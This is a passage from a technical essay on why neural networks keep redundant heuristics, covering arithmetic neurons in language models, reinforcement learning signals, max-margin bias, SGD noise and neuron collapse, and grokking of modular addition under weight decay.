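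Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three Llama-3 models use a shared core of neurons whether a sum is written in symbols, as Python code or as a word problem. When a model succeeded in one format and failed in another, copying these neurons' activity from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. But late neurons help produce the answer, so the copying may have transferred the answer itself. The result suggests that the formats share a final stage of processing, though it doesn't show whether one algorithm or many rules produce the input to that stage.

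### Why low loss means something different in text

In the image tasks, a network could fit every training example, and the residuals all shrank towards zero. This isn't possible with text, because even a perfect model can't always predict the next token. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) defines the entropy rate of a language as the uncertainty per symbol that remains even with unlimited context.

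Large residuals on single tokens can cancel on average, as with GPT-2's sentences about Mary and John. If a word follows a phrase 60% of the time and the model gives it a probability of 0.6, the residual is 0.4 in 60% of cases and −0.6 in the other 40%, so the average is zero.

Now take a feature $f$ that the model doesn't use yet. Let $A$ stand for everything it does use, let $y$ be 1 when the word appears and 0 otherwise, and suppose the model's probability $p$ is exactly right given $A$. The average push on the weight of $f$ is then

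$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-p)\,f\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Cov}(y, f \mid A)\bigr] .$$

The right-hand side measures whether $f$ and the word still tend to occur together among contexts with the same $A$. If $f$ adds no information about the word, the average push is zero, even if the residuals on single tokens are large. If $f$ does add information, the average push is usually nonzero, but it can be zero when $f$ helps only when combined with something else, as in the XOR task.

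Starvation should therefore be milder here than in a task that a network can fit perfectly. After the model learns one useful feature, the gradient still favors others that add information, but not those that duplicate what it has already learned.

Sums that the heuristics already get right with high confidence therefore contribute almost no average gradient towards learning a new algorithm. The sums they get wrong can still contribute, but these may be rare. If, to use made-up numbers, one token in 100,000 were the answer to a sum and the heuristics failed on 5% of sums, only one token in two million would provide a gradient towards the new algorithm. A weak gradient doesn't always mean slow learning, because Adam, a common optimiser, enlarges updates for weights whose gradients are usually small. But anything else that changes the same weights can still interfere.

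Pythia was bad at arithmetic, so it can't have kept its heuristics only because they rarely failed and left little error to learn from. At the end of training, it got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right in Nikankin and colleagues' test. Kantamneni and Tegmark measured 77.2% accuracy on additions, with smaller numbers and added instructions, but that still leaves many errors.

Sums may have been too uncommon in Llama3-8B's training text for it to learn a single algorithm. Or training on its errors may mostly have improved the rules it already had. Its mistakes seem to come from weak or patchy rules, so strengthening one would lower the loss at once, whereas half of a new algorithm might not help at all. This is Vaintrob and Panickssery's argument about stepwise search, and it would apply even if sums had been common enough to give a strong training signal.

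### What reinforcement learning changes

Developers now train most language models further after they have learned from ordinary text. In reinforcement learning for mathematics, the model writes its own solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. This changes the signal. If the model gives the correct answer with probability $p$, ordinary training on that answer raises its logit in proportion to $1-p$. The expected reward is $p$ itself, and its slope with respect to the logit is

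$$p\,(1-p) .$$

Ordinary training and reinforcement learning give almost equal signals when $p$ is close to 1. When $p$ is 0.001, ordinary training gives a signal of 0.999 and reinforcement learning gives about 0.001, because the model almost never produces the answer that would earn the reward. The reward also doesn't depend on how the network computed the answer, so it reinforces heuristics that work as much as an algorithm that works.

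This fits the explanation in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) that the method succeeds only when the original model already makes the desired behaviour likely enough. *Select and Improve* (2026) similarly found that reinforcement learning on mathematics mainly selected and refined reasoning patterns from earlier training, and observed no new ones.

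Other researchers disagree. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes work in which long training, or training on tasks that combine simpler skills, led to solutions the original model had not produced in many attempts. The dispute is hard to settle because a strategy that looks new may have been present in the original model but very rare. It is also mostly about the steps models write down, and a model could write better steps while using the same neurons for each small sum.

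In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on addition after each of three successive stages of post-training: training on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. A linear classifier could read the carries from the model's internal activity about equally well after the first stage and after the last.

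Changing a carry was much harder. Dalton chose pairs of sums in which a different carry should change exactly one digit of the answer, and swapped the part of the activity that seemed to hold the carry. The model then gave the predicted answer in 1 of 64 cases in the first version and 8 of 64 in the last. The model may not use a separate carry. In Claude's two pathways, for example, the carry is implicit in the estimate of the sum, so there would be no separate signal to swap. Dalton notes that the interventions may also have targeted the wrong places.

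The written working changed more clearly. All three versions were more accurate when given the last version's solutions before answering. These results cover only finished solutions, and the last version often failed to finish six-digit sums.

None of these studies tracked individual heuristic neurons through reinforcement learning, so the training might change them. But a model that writes out a long sum one column at a time only has to compute small sums internally, and a table of single-digit sums handles those well. Writing out the steps better could therefore reduce the errors that might otherwise push the model towards a more general internal algorithm.

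## Training on after every example is classified correctly

Pythia still got most sums wrong when its training ended, so its errors could in principle have kept changing its heuristics. Smaller networks often learn to classify every training example correctly, and researchers sometimes keep training them long afterwards. If there is no penalty on the weights, they then change only because of the small residuals that cross-entropy never quite eliminates and the randomness of the training steps.

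### Slow growth towards the largest margin

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where the small residuals lead. They studied logistic regression on data that the model can separate perfectly, trained by gradient descent without noise, and proved that the weights eventually follow

$$w(t) = \hat w\,\log t + \rho(t) .$$

Here $\hat w$ is the smallest set of weights (by sum of squares) that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets, so the weights keep growing and their direction turns towards $\hat w$. $\hat w$ is the max-margin solution, which has the largest worst-case margin for the size of its weights. The starting weights don't affect this direction, and neither does the learning rate if it is small enough.

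Once margins are large, an example whose margin is 5 above another's has a residual about 150 times smaller. The gaps between margins widen as the weights grow, so eventually only the examples with the smallest margins still move the weights.

Because the margin grows in proportion to $\log t$, adding 5 to it means multiplying the training time by $e^5$, or about 150. In the earlier example with a strong and a weak feature, the margin reached 10 at time 21,800 and would reach 15 only at about 3.2 million. The error in the direction also shrinks slowly, as $1/\log t$, so halving the error left after a thousand steps takes about a million steps in total.

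The theorem has different consequences for exact and partial redundancy. When features are exact copies, the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights gives them equal weight, so late training moves the ratio of their weights toward one. The gap between the weights never closes, but it shrinks relative to the weights as both grow.

When heuristics are only partly redundant, late training can favour one of them. Suppose heuristic A is right on all ten training examples, while B is right on nine and outputs zero on the tenth. The smallest weights on A and B that give every example a margin of at least 1 are $a=1$ and $b=0$, so the max-margin solution gives B no weight. The table shows the solution to the training equations when both weights start at zero.

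| A's weight | B's weight | B's share of the total | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 37% | 90 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 29% | 19,000 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 20% | 450 million |

So noiseless training does tend to consolidate here, but far too slowly to matter. B's weight keeps growing, only more slowly than A's.

Soudry and colleagues also trained an ordinary image network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data (epochs), without regularization.

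| Epoch | Training loss | Training error | Validation error | Size of last layer's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 12.4% | 13.6 |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 20.3 |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0% | 8.92% | 25.9 |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 8.9% | 27.5 |

The weights grew by about 7 between epochs 50 and 400 and by another 7 between 400 and 4,000, which is roughly logarithmic. Accuracy hardly changed after epoch 400. The experiment doesn't show whether the network's internal features changed, and the theorem doesn't cover this because it assumes fixed features. The theorem extends to deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer while the others stay fixed. Its result also depends on the optimiser. On a small dataset, Adam had not reached the max-margin solution after two million epochs.

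### How noise finds a direction

Most networks train by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Gradient noise is the difference between the batch's gradient and the gradient over the whole dataset.

The noise in SGD comes from the same residuals as the gradient. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for squared error, SGD on single examples is equivalent to training on the full dataset with random errors added to the labels. The variance of these errors is proportional to the training loss, so both the gradient and the noise vanish if a network fits its data perfectly. The noise continues only if something keeps the residuals above zero, such as an experimenter randomly changing the labels at every step.

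Random pushes average to zero, so one might expect them only to make the weights wander. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, explain why they produce a steady drift instead. Large networks usually have many settings of the weights with zero loss, which form the floor of a valley. Let $u$ be the position along the floor and $v$ the distance from it, and let the steepness of the walls vary along the valley:

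$$L = \tfrac12\,h(u)\,v^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = \tfrac12\,h'(u)\,v^2 .$$

On the floor, $v$ is zero and so is the gradient along the valley. Noise pushes the weights up one wall or the other. Since $v^2$ is positive on both sides, the gradient along $u$ has the same sign on both, and gradient descent moves the weights towards the part of the valley where the walls are less steep. No gradient along the floor opposes these small movements, so they add up.

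With label noise, the average $v^2$ is proportional to the learning rate $\eta$, and each step also multiplies the gradient by $\eta$. The drift per step is therefore proportional to $\eta^2$, and a substantial change takes on the order of $1/\eta^2$ steps. Ignoring a constant that depends on the problem, that is a hundred steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and a million at 0.001. As long as the label noise continues, lowering the learning rate slows this drift but doesn't stop it.

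Li and colleagues apply this to an overparameterized linear model in which only $\kappa$ of $d$ inputs matter. SGD with label noise needs a number of examples proportional to $\kappa\ln d$, while noiseless gradient descent started from large weights needs a number proportional to $d$. With 10 relevant inputs out of 10,000, $\kappa\ln d$ is about 92 and $d$ is 10,000.

In that model, the drift acts like a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients. This can eliminate an input whose contribution other inputs can replace with less total weight. But unlike a squared penalty, it doesn't depend on how weight is divided among exact copies of an input, so a total weight of 5 incurs the same penalty however it is split.

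### Neurons that die or become identical

Training cannot move a network out of certain settings of its weights. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, along with its constant term, the neuron outputs zero and (for most common types of neuron) receives no gradient, so its weights stay at zero. If two neurons in the same layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they receive the same update from every batch and stay identical. In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) studied when noise drives a network into these settings.

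The noise on a nearly dead neuron is proportional to its weights, because a neuron with tiny weights barely affects the output. Such noise can shrink a weight even when the average update would increase it. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by either 1.6 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average weight rises by 10% a step because it grows very large in a few runs. But one step of each kind multiplies the weight by 0.96, so in nearly every run it ends up close to zero.

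In continuous time, a weight that would grow at rate $\mu$ without noise, and has noise of relative strength $\zeta$, collapses to zero when

$$\frac{\zeta^2}{2} > \mu .$$

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a loss that has two minima and a peak at zero. With $\mu = 1.5$, the noise threshold is $\zeta = 1.73$. In their simulations, weights settled near the minima when $\zeta$ was 0.1 but collapsed onto the peak when it was 2.5. Strong enough noise can therefore hold a network at weights that raise its training loss.

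For a single neuron with one input $x$ and label $y$, trained on squared error with label noise, the condition for the neuron to die becomes

$$\frac{\sigma'(0)\,\eta\,\zeta^2}{2} > \frac{\left|\sum_i x_i y_i\right|}{\sum_i x_i^2} .$$

Here $\sigma'(0)$ is the slope of the neuron's response at zero, and $\zeta$ is now the size of the label noise. The right side measures how strongly the input predicts the label. If $y = x$ and the slope is 1, the right side is 1, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the noise would need a standard deviation of about 4.5, several times the typical size of the labels.

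A spare neuron in a larger network should die much more easily. If other neurons already fit the labels, then $y$ in the condition becomes the part of the labels they don't fit, which the spare neuron's input hardly predicts. Chen and colleagues' theorem covers only a single neuron, but this extension suggests that noise could remove redundant neurons that minimizing the training error alone would not.

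Whether two neurons become identical is harder to analyse. Chen and colleagues give a general sufficient condition for noise to attract the weights to such sets, but they rely on experiments for identical neurons. In a two-neuron network trained with label noise, the two neurons' weights converged. Higher learning rates and more noise sped this up, but beyond a threshold the weights no longer converged.

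The same process can prevent a network from learning a feature. In a two-layer linear network trained to imitate a teacher, under simplifying assumptions, any pattern with a strength below $\eta\zeta^2/2$ stays unlearned. Chen and colleagues trained such networks for 50,000 steps at a high learning rate, then for 10,000 at a tenth of that rate. Lowering the rate lowers the threshold, but weights already close to zero take a long time to grow back. Networks trained with more noise did better on new data, because most of the weak patterns in their data came from noisy labels. But the threshold depends only on a pattern's strength, so a weak but genuine feature would also go unlearned. Noise of this kind can therefore add to gradient starvation.

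For deep networks, the main evidence comes from VGG-16, an image network trained on CIFAR-10 for 100,000 steps, and ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-100 for a million steps. In some layers, Chen and colleagues found large groups of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. They counted the independent neurons, excluding those with weights below 10% of the layer's maximum and treating neurons as identical when their normalized distance was below 0.1. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons. In VGG-16, the fraction of independent neurons fell sharply where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512, as one would expect if noise removes excess capacity.

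They also held the learning rate at 0.1 long after the training loss and test accuracy had levelled off, lowering it only after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps. Waiting longer left fewer independent neurons and gave higher final test accuracy, so the network was evidently still changing after the loss had levelled off.

But all of these deep networks were trained with weight decay of 0.0005, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of noise. Weight decay also shrinks any weight that has no gradient, and the gap between two neurons that receive the same gradient. The shrinkage per step is proportional to the learning rate, and the momentum setting that Chen and colleagues used makes it about ten times larger. Over 100,000 steps, decay alone would reduce such a weight or gap to 61% of its original size at a learning rate of 0.001, to 0.7% at 0.01, and to practically nothing at 0.1. A higher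 learning rate could therefore leave fewer independent neurons even without noise.

Chen and colleagues' label-noise experiments better separate the effect of noise from that of weight decay. They kept the learning rate and weight decay fixed and gave a larger share of each batch random wrong labels, which left fewer independent neurons. This is good evidence that noise contributes, although it doesn't show that noise would be enough without weight decay. According to the theory, smaller batches should have the same effect as a higher learning rate, but changing the batch size had no such simple effect. They suggest that the way they sampled and altered the images may be responsible.

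### Large steps that keep the errors up

Andriushchenko and colleagues leave weight decay out of their main experiments to avoid confusion with its effects. They use learning rates large enough to stop the network from fitting its data, instead of adding label noise.

In a valley whose walls have curvature $\lambda$, gradient descent converges only if the learning rate is below $2/\lambda$. At a higher learning rate, it overshoots the floor. In a simple valley it would then diverge, but in a neural network it can bounce between the walls for a long time, while the loss stays on a plateau well above zero and the residuals and noise remain large. When the experimenters lower the learning rate, the network fits the data.

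They trained DenseNets, another type of image network, on three sets of photographs. They then measured the share of a layer's features that were both active on an image and distinct, counting highly correlated features as one. Near the output, this share was typically 50–60% with small steps and 10–20% with large ones. Features became sparser the longer the plateau lasted. On CIFAR-100, in the simplest setup, test error was about 60% with small steps and 35% with large ones.

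Both large steps and the randomness of SGD seem necessary for the sparsity. In a linear test problem where 20 of the 200 inputs mattered, SGD with large steps moved towards a sparse solution, but full-dataset gradient descent with large steps generally did not find the sparsest one. It is less clear how much of the sparsity is consolidation, because the share of active features can fall when each neuron responds to fewer images, even if the network uses as many neurons as before. Andriushchenko and colleagues also leave open whether sparser features cause the better accuracy.

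Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, tested large learning rates on data with a misleading cue. In their coloured-digit dataset, the colour matches the digit in all but 2.5% of training images. In "Double MNIST", each image contains two digits. The label is the dimmer one, and the brighter one matches it in all but 2.5% of training images too. The researchers trained most networks at a constant learning rate, without weight decay, until the networks classified every training image correctly, and then tested them on images where the cue was no longer reliable. The table gives the lowest and highest average accuracy across learning rates.

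| Network | Coloured digits | Double MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 72.7–76.1% | 69.3–72.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 68.3–91.5% | 85.4–95.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 55.7–86.4% | 42.0–95.7% |

Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable. The networks also became easier to compress, meaning they kept more of their accuracy when the experimenters deleted neurons. The effect was large in the ResNets and small in the fully connected network.

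Barsbey and colleagues attribute the robustness to the exceptions, the few images where the cue is wrong. Early in training, the network relies on the cue. A high learning rate makes its logits grow quickly, so it soon misclassifies the exceptions with high confidence. If exceptions make up 2.5% of images, they account for 16% of the total residual when the cue gives a margin of 2, and 79% when it gives a margin of 5.

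For a network that uses only the cue, the two pushes balance at a margin of about 3.7, according to the formula from the XOR task. With small steps, the network would approach this margin gradually and could then memorize the exceptions while still relying on the cue. A large step could overshoot the margin and cause a strong correction.

The supplement to *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* provides some direct evidence for such corrections, from tracking single neurons in a ResNet-18 trained on coloured digits. At the high learning rate, nearly all the neurons that responded more to the digit than to colour after about ten steps still did so at the end, while those that responded more to colour were much less likely to stay that way. In a smaller network, large updates repeatedly reversed a neuron's growing reliance on colour.

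This is closer to replacing a heuristic than anything in the collapse experiments, but it happens before the network has fitted its data. It also requires exceptions to the heuristic, as learning XOR alongside a shortcut does.

### Merging copies and merging heuristics

When two neurons become identical, they do together what one neuron could do with twice the outgoing weights. This makes the network easier to compress but doesn't give it a new algorithm. Two different heuristics are harder to merge. If the neurons that detect a digit became identical to those that detect the pattern on top of it, the network would lose one of its two sources of evidence and its loss would rise. To replace both heuristics with a third, the network would first have to learn the third, and neither the drift along a valley nor the collapse onto a trap explains how that would happen.

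*Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) extends the theory from neurons to larger parts of a network, modeling collapse as a series of transitions in which subnetworks synchronize. The theory relies on the subnetworks being interchangeable, like neurons in a layer. Attention heads in the same layer are also interchangeable, so Singh and colleagues' eight induction heads would be natural candidates for collapse. But they had not merged into one by the end of training, perhaps because the loss was so low that little noise remained.

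Whether noise simplifies a network also depends on the kind of noise. Noise from batches or labels affects identical neurons identically, so it can't separate them. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) found that cloned neurons stayed identical under ordinary SGD, but in a simple network they began to diverge after a single step with noise added to each weight separately, even though the noise was only about 1% as large as the gradient. Dropout also separated them. Cloned neurons in vision transformers separated too, but didn't move far.

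The effect of ordinary SGD noise depends on how large the noise is. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) describes a network in which SGD aligned many neurons until there were effectively only four, and notes that this can occur when the noise is large. In Chen and colleagues' theory, a low enough learning rate keeps any neuron with a useful signal below the threshold for collapse, however long training continues.

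Whether spare units die can depend on the optimiser. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) trained networks to imitate a teacher whose outputs contained random noise. With SGD, the spare units died at every noise level tested. With AdamW, they survived at every nonzero level and fitted the noise. AdamW enlarges small updates, so a spare unit that would barely move under SGD can still learn something useless.

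This makes it hard to predict what happens in language models, which developers usually train with Adam or one of its variants. The residuals on individual tokens stay large, so the gradient noise persists even when the average gradient is small. Noise could therefore remove redundant neurons or heads throughout training, or an adaptive optimiser could keep them in use. The deep networks in Chen's, Andriushchenko's and Barsbey's experiments all classified images, so the results don't show which effect is stronger in language models. Counting near-identical neurons in Pythia's published checkpoints would be a simple first test.

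## Modular addition under weight decay: what is removed and what stays duplicated

Chen and colleagues used weight decay in all their deep networks, but its effect is easier to see in small networks that learn addition modulo a prime number. Each network takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so 100 and 50 give 37.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. It fitted the training pairs within about 1,400 epochs but failed on the other pairs until around epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

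By the end, the network was adding angles, much like the clock hands in GPT-J. It turned each number $a$ into the angle $2\pi k a/113$ for a few frequencies $k$, added the two angles, and gave each possible answer $c$ the logit

$$z_c = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113} ,$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the strength of each wave. Every cosine equals 1 at the correct answer, and elsewhere the waves partly cancel. The main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With fitted strengths, this formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits. Removing the five frequencies made the network worse than guessing.

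### Replacing memorized answers

Nanda and colleagues tested when the network began to rely on the waves by removing the five frequencies from the logits at earlier stages of training and measuring the loss on the training pairs. At first the network fitted those pairs without the waves, so it must have memorized them. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 it relied increasingly on the waves, although its ordinary training loss stayed flat. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000 the size of the weights fell sharply, the memorized answers largely disappeared, and test loss dropped. In the same set-up without weight decay or other regularization, the network never grokked.

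This is the clearest case so far of training replacing a mechanism that already fitted the data. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights that store the memorized answers, so the residuals never vanish, and they also train the waves. The logit penalty in spectral decoupling likewise keeps the residuals from vanishing. Some harmful leftovers remained in the finished network, since removing everything except the five frequencies from its logits lowered its loss by 70%.

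In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain why the wave circuit replaces memorization. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Memorizing more pairs takes larger weights, but the wave circuit works for new pairs without larger weights. It is therefore more efficient than memorization only above some number of training pairs.

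This predicts that weight decay can also undo generalization. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs until they generalized, then continued training them on a small subset. With a small enough subset, accuracy on the other pairs fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The subset size at which this happened didn't depend on the strength of weight decay. The theory had predicted both results, which makes them good evidence for it. They also show that weight decay favours whichever mechanism fits the training data with smaller weights, even if that mechanism only memorizes the answers.

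Varma and colleagues expected that networks near the crossover might settle on a mixture. At least 6 of 200 runs ended with clearly intermediate test accuracy. In one run they picked out, accuracy stayed around 55% for ten million epochs, then rose to 100% as the weights suddenly shrank. They suspect that a more efficient wave circuit replaced a less efficient one, but they didn't check.

Under weight decay, the solution a network ends up with still depends on what it has already learned. Networks that started from random weights needed roughly 2,000 training pairs to reach about 70% test accuracy, while networks that had already generalized stayed at that level with only 800 to 1,000. On small datasets, networks that started from the general solution also ended with lower training loss than those that started from random weights. So weight decay can replace a working mechanism, but it doesn't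 reliably lead to the best one.

Researchers still usually explain grokking in terms of competing circuits, and Barez and colleagues present this explanation in their 2026 survey.

### The cost of keeping two copies

Weight decay can remove memorized answers, but whether it also removes duplicate circuits depends on how many weights each copy multiplies together.

Suppose a circuit produces a logit $z$ as the product of $L$ weights, one for each layer that the signal passes through. The sum of their squares is smallest when all the weights are equal. Each is then $z^{1/L}$, and the cost is

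$$L\,z^{2/L} .$$

Two separate circuits that each supply half the logit cost

$$2L\left(\frac z2\right)^{2/L} = 2^{\,1-2/L}\; L\,z^{2/L} .$$

Splitting the logit therefore multiplies the cost by $2^{1-2/L}$. The table gives this factor along with the one for an uneven split.

| Weights per circuit | Logit split 90/10 | Logit split 50/50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 1.26 |
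| 4 | 1.26 | 1.41 |

With one weight per circuit, splitting the output equally between two circuits halves the weight decay penalty, as in the earlier example of two copies whose weights must add up to 5. With two weights per circuit, the penalty is the same for every split, so weight decay doesn't push toward any of them. With three or more, the penalty is lower for one circuit than for two.

The cheapest solution is not always the one that training reaches, so it helps to follow the weights over time. Let every weight in the first circuit be $u$ and every weight in the second be $v$. Write $r$ for the residual and $\lambda$ for the strength of weight decay. Then

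$$\frac{du}{dt} = r\,u^{L-1} - \lambda u , \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = r\,v^{L-1} - \lambda v ,$$

and the ratio of the two changes according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac uv = r\left(u^{L-2} - v^{L-2}\right) .$$

Weight decay shrinks both circuits by the same percentage, so the decay term cancels and doesn't directly favour either circuit. The gradient from the errors determines whether the ratio between them changes. With one weight per circuit, the smaller copy catches up. With two, the ratio stays fixed, and with three or more, the larger copy pulls ahead, much as head starts grew in Allen-Zhu and Li's networks.

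Weight decay keeps the residual $r$ from shrinking towards zero, which would almost stop the growth of any gap between two nearly equal circuits. Once the circuits have grown until the errors and the decay balance, $r\,u^{L-2}$ equals $\lambda$, and a small percentage gap between them grows at the rate $(L-2)\lambda$. With $L = 3$ weights per circuit and $\lambda = 0.01$, a 1% gap takes about 230 units of time to reach 10%.

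Varma and colleagues prove a more general result about the solution with the smallest weight penalty, for circuits that give identical logits on the training data but differ in efficiency. Their $\kappa$ plays the role of $L$. When $\kappa$ is below 2, every circuit contributes to the logit, and more efficient circuits contribute more. When $\kappa$ is 2 or above, any circuit less efficient than the most efficient one contributes nothing. In their simulation of grokking, $\kappa$ is 1.2 and the memorizing circuit needs weights twice as large as the generalizing circuit to produce the same logit. By their formula, the generalizing circuit should supply eight times as much of the logit as the memorizing one, so about a ninth of the logit would still come from memorization.

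Only the weights that each copy needs for itself count towards $L$. Two neurons in the same hidden layer may share everything before and after them, so each needs only its own incoming and outgoing weights. In that case $L = 2$, and duplicating the neuron does not increase the weight decay penalty. Weight decay could therefore remove a duplicate of a whole deep circuit while leaving duplicate neurons in place. Nanda and colleagues' main network had 44 neurons devoted to frequency 14, which would be consistent with this, though a network may need many neurons to compute one wave accurately.

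These equations also assume plain gradient descent with a squared penalty. Nanda's and Varma's groups used AdamW, which rescales each weight's gradient but not its decay, so the two may balance differently in their networks.

### Why several frequencies remain

In Nanda and colleagues' network, a signal passes through at least four weight matrices between the input and the logits. If the network's five frequencies were separate copies of one circuit, the calculation suggests that weight decay would favour keeping only one.

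A single frequency gives the highest logit to the correct answer every time, but it gives almost as high a logit to some wrong answers. With frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 steps of that wave come to 112/113 of a full turn. Frequency 35 scores the same wrong answer at −0.99, so adding it rules that answer out. An answer that is off by 16 still scores highly on both, so other frequencies are needed to lower its score.

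The next table adds the network's frequencies one at a time. For each set of frequencies, it lists the margin over the strongest wrong answer when each wave has strength 1, and the weight penalty for reaching a margin of 2.4, relative to the penalty with all five frequencies. I assume equal strengths and a separate circuit for each frequency.

| Frequencies | Margin at strength 1 | Relative cost, 2 weights per circuit | Relative cost, 4 weights per circuit |
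|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.0015 | 312 | 7.9 |
| 14, 35 | 0.045 | 22 | 2.9 |
| 14, 35, 52 | 0.53 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 14, 35, 41, 52 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 2.4 | 1 | 1 |
| All 56 | 56.5 | 0.48 | 2.3 |

Frequency 14 alone would need a strength of about 1,560 to match the margin of the five frequencies. Even with four weights per circuit, where splitting adds a large penalty, the penalty for using it alone is nearly eight times that for using the five. Weight decay therefore favours several frequencies even when it would remove an exact copy of any of them. In the last column, using all 56 has a higher penalty than using five, because each extra circuit adds its own penalty and the extra margin no longer makes up for it.

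Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* that, under one measure of weight size, the network with the largest margin uses every frequency, and each of its active neurons uses only one. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input, trained on all possible pairs. For addition modulo 113, which has 56 frequencies, it requires at least 448 neurons.

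The best network needs every frequency because it gives all the wrong answers the same logit, and a curve that is high at one point and equally low everywhere else contains every frequency. If the network leaves some out, the wrong answers get unequal logits, and the one with the highest logit limits the margin.

The theorem uses a less common measure of weight size, the sum of the cubes of the neurons' sizes. In these networks a neuron's output also grows with the cube of its size, so splitting a logit between identical neurons doesn't change the total penalty, as in the column with two weights per circuit. Under ordinary weight decay, splitting it between two neurons would multiply the penalty by 1.26, because the penalty grows with only the square of a neuron's size. By the same calculation as in the table, the penalty for all 56 frequencies would then be about 1.4 times that for Nanda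 and colleagues' five. This may partly explain why their networks used only a few frequencies, although they also trained on only some of the pairs and used a different kind of neuron.

*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* calls these circuits redundant but also says that they give complementary information. Both descriptions are reasonable. One frequency is enough for accuracy, so the rest are redundant if only accuracy matters. But the margin matters under cross-entropy with weight decay, and there the circuits are only partially redundant, because each scores some wrong answers almost as high as the correct one, and these wrong answers differ between circuits. In this respect the circuits resemble the two modules for the mixed digits.

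We can apply the rescaling test suggested for those modules here. If we remove frequency 42 and strengthen the other four to the same total, the margin falls from 2.4 to 1.4, so the frequency contributed something that strengthening the others can't replace. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly, though they didn't rescale the others.

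Which frequencies a network uses still depends on chance. Varma and colleagues say they are typically the strongest ones at random initialization, and some sets may be more efficient than others. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks the same way from other starting weights, and these used different sets of three or four frequencies. So weight decay can favour having several frequencies without leading every network to the same set.

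The type of regularization also affects the number of frequencies. Networks trained with dropout instead of weight decay also grokked, and used between five and nine frequencies. Some of the extra frequencies may protect against the loss of neurons, but Nanda and colleagues suggest that these networks also hadn't trained for long enough. None of their networks grokked with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. Splitting a computation increases this penalty by a factor of $2^{1-1/L}$, which is more than it increases the weight decay penalty. They speculate that this prevented the network from spreading the computation over enough neurons.

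### When logits grow too large

Without weight decay, a network that has memorized its training data can keep lowering its loss without learning anything new. Doubling all the logits doubles every margin and changes no prediction, and many networks can scale their logits this way by enlarging their weights. As the residuals shrink, the gradient that reaches a half-formed wave circuit shrinks too.

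Weight decay penalizes the weight growth needed to enlarge the network's existing logits. At some point, adding another frequency increases the margin for a smaller penalty than enlarging those logits further. On this view, regularization both removes memorized answers and leaves enough error for the network to learn additional circuits.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trained small networks on modular arithmetic without weight decay. After the networks fitted the training data, their updates pointed increasingly in the direction that only enlarges the logits. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and this direction reached 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. In exact arithmetic, the late growth of the margins would still slowly improve the solution, but on a real computer rounding can stop that growth first.

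Softmax, the many-answer version of the sigmoid, turns logits into probabilities by dividing each logit's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so in the common 32-bit format, adding anything much smaller than one ten-millionth to 1 leaves exactly 1. When the correct logit is far enough ahead, the exponentials of the wrong ones are too small to change the sum, so the correct answer gets a probability of exactly 1 and a residual of exactly 0. With a single wrong answer, this happens at a margin of about 7 in 16-bit, 16 in 32-bit and 36 in 64-bit format.

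Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. The wrong answers' logits can still receive tiny gradients, so training doesn't stop entirely. To check that losing the correct answer's gradient mattered, they set it to zero themselves, and generalization stopped in much the same way.

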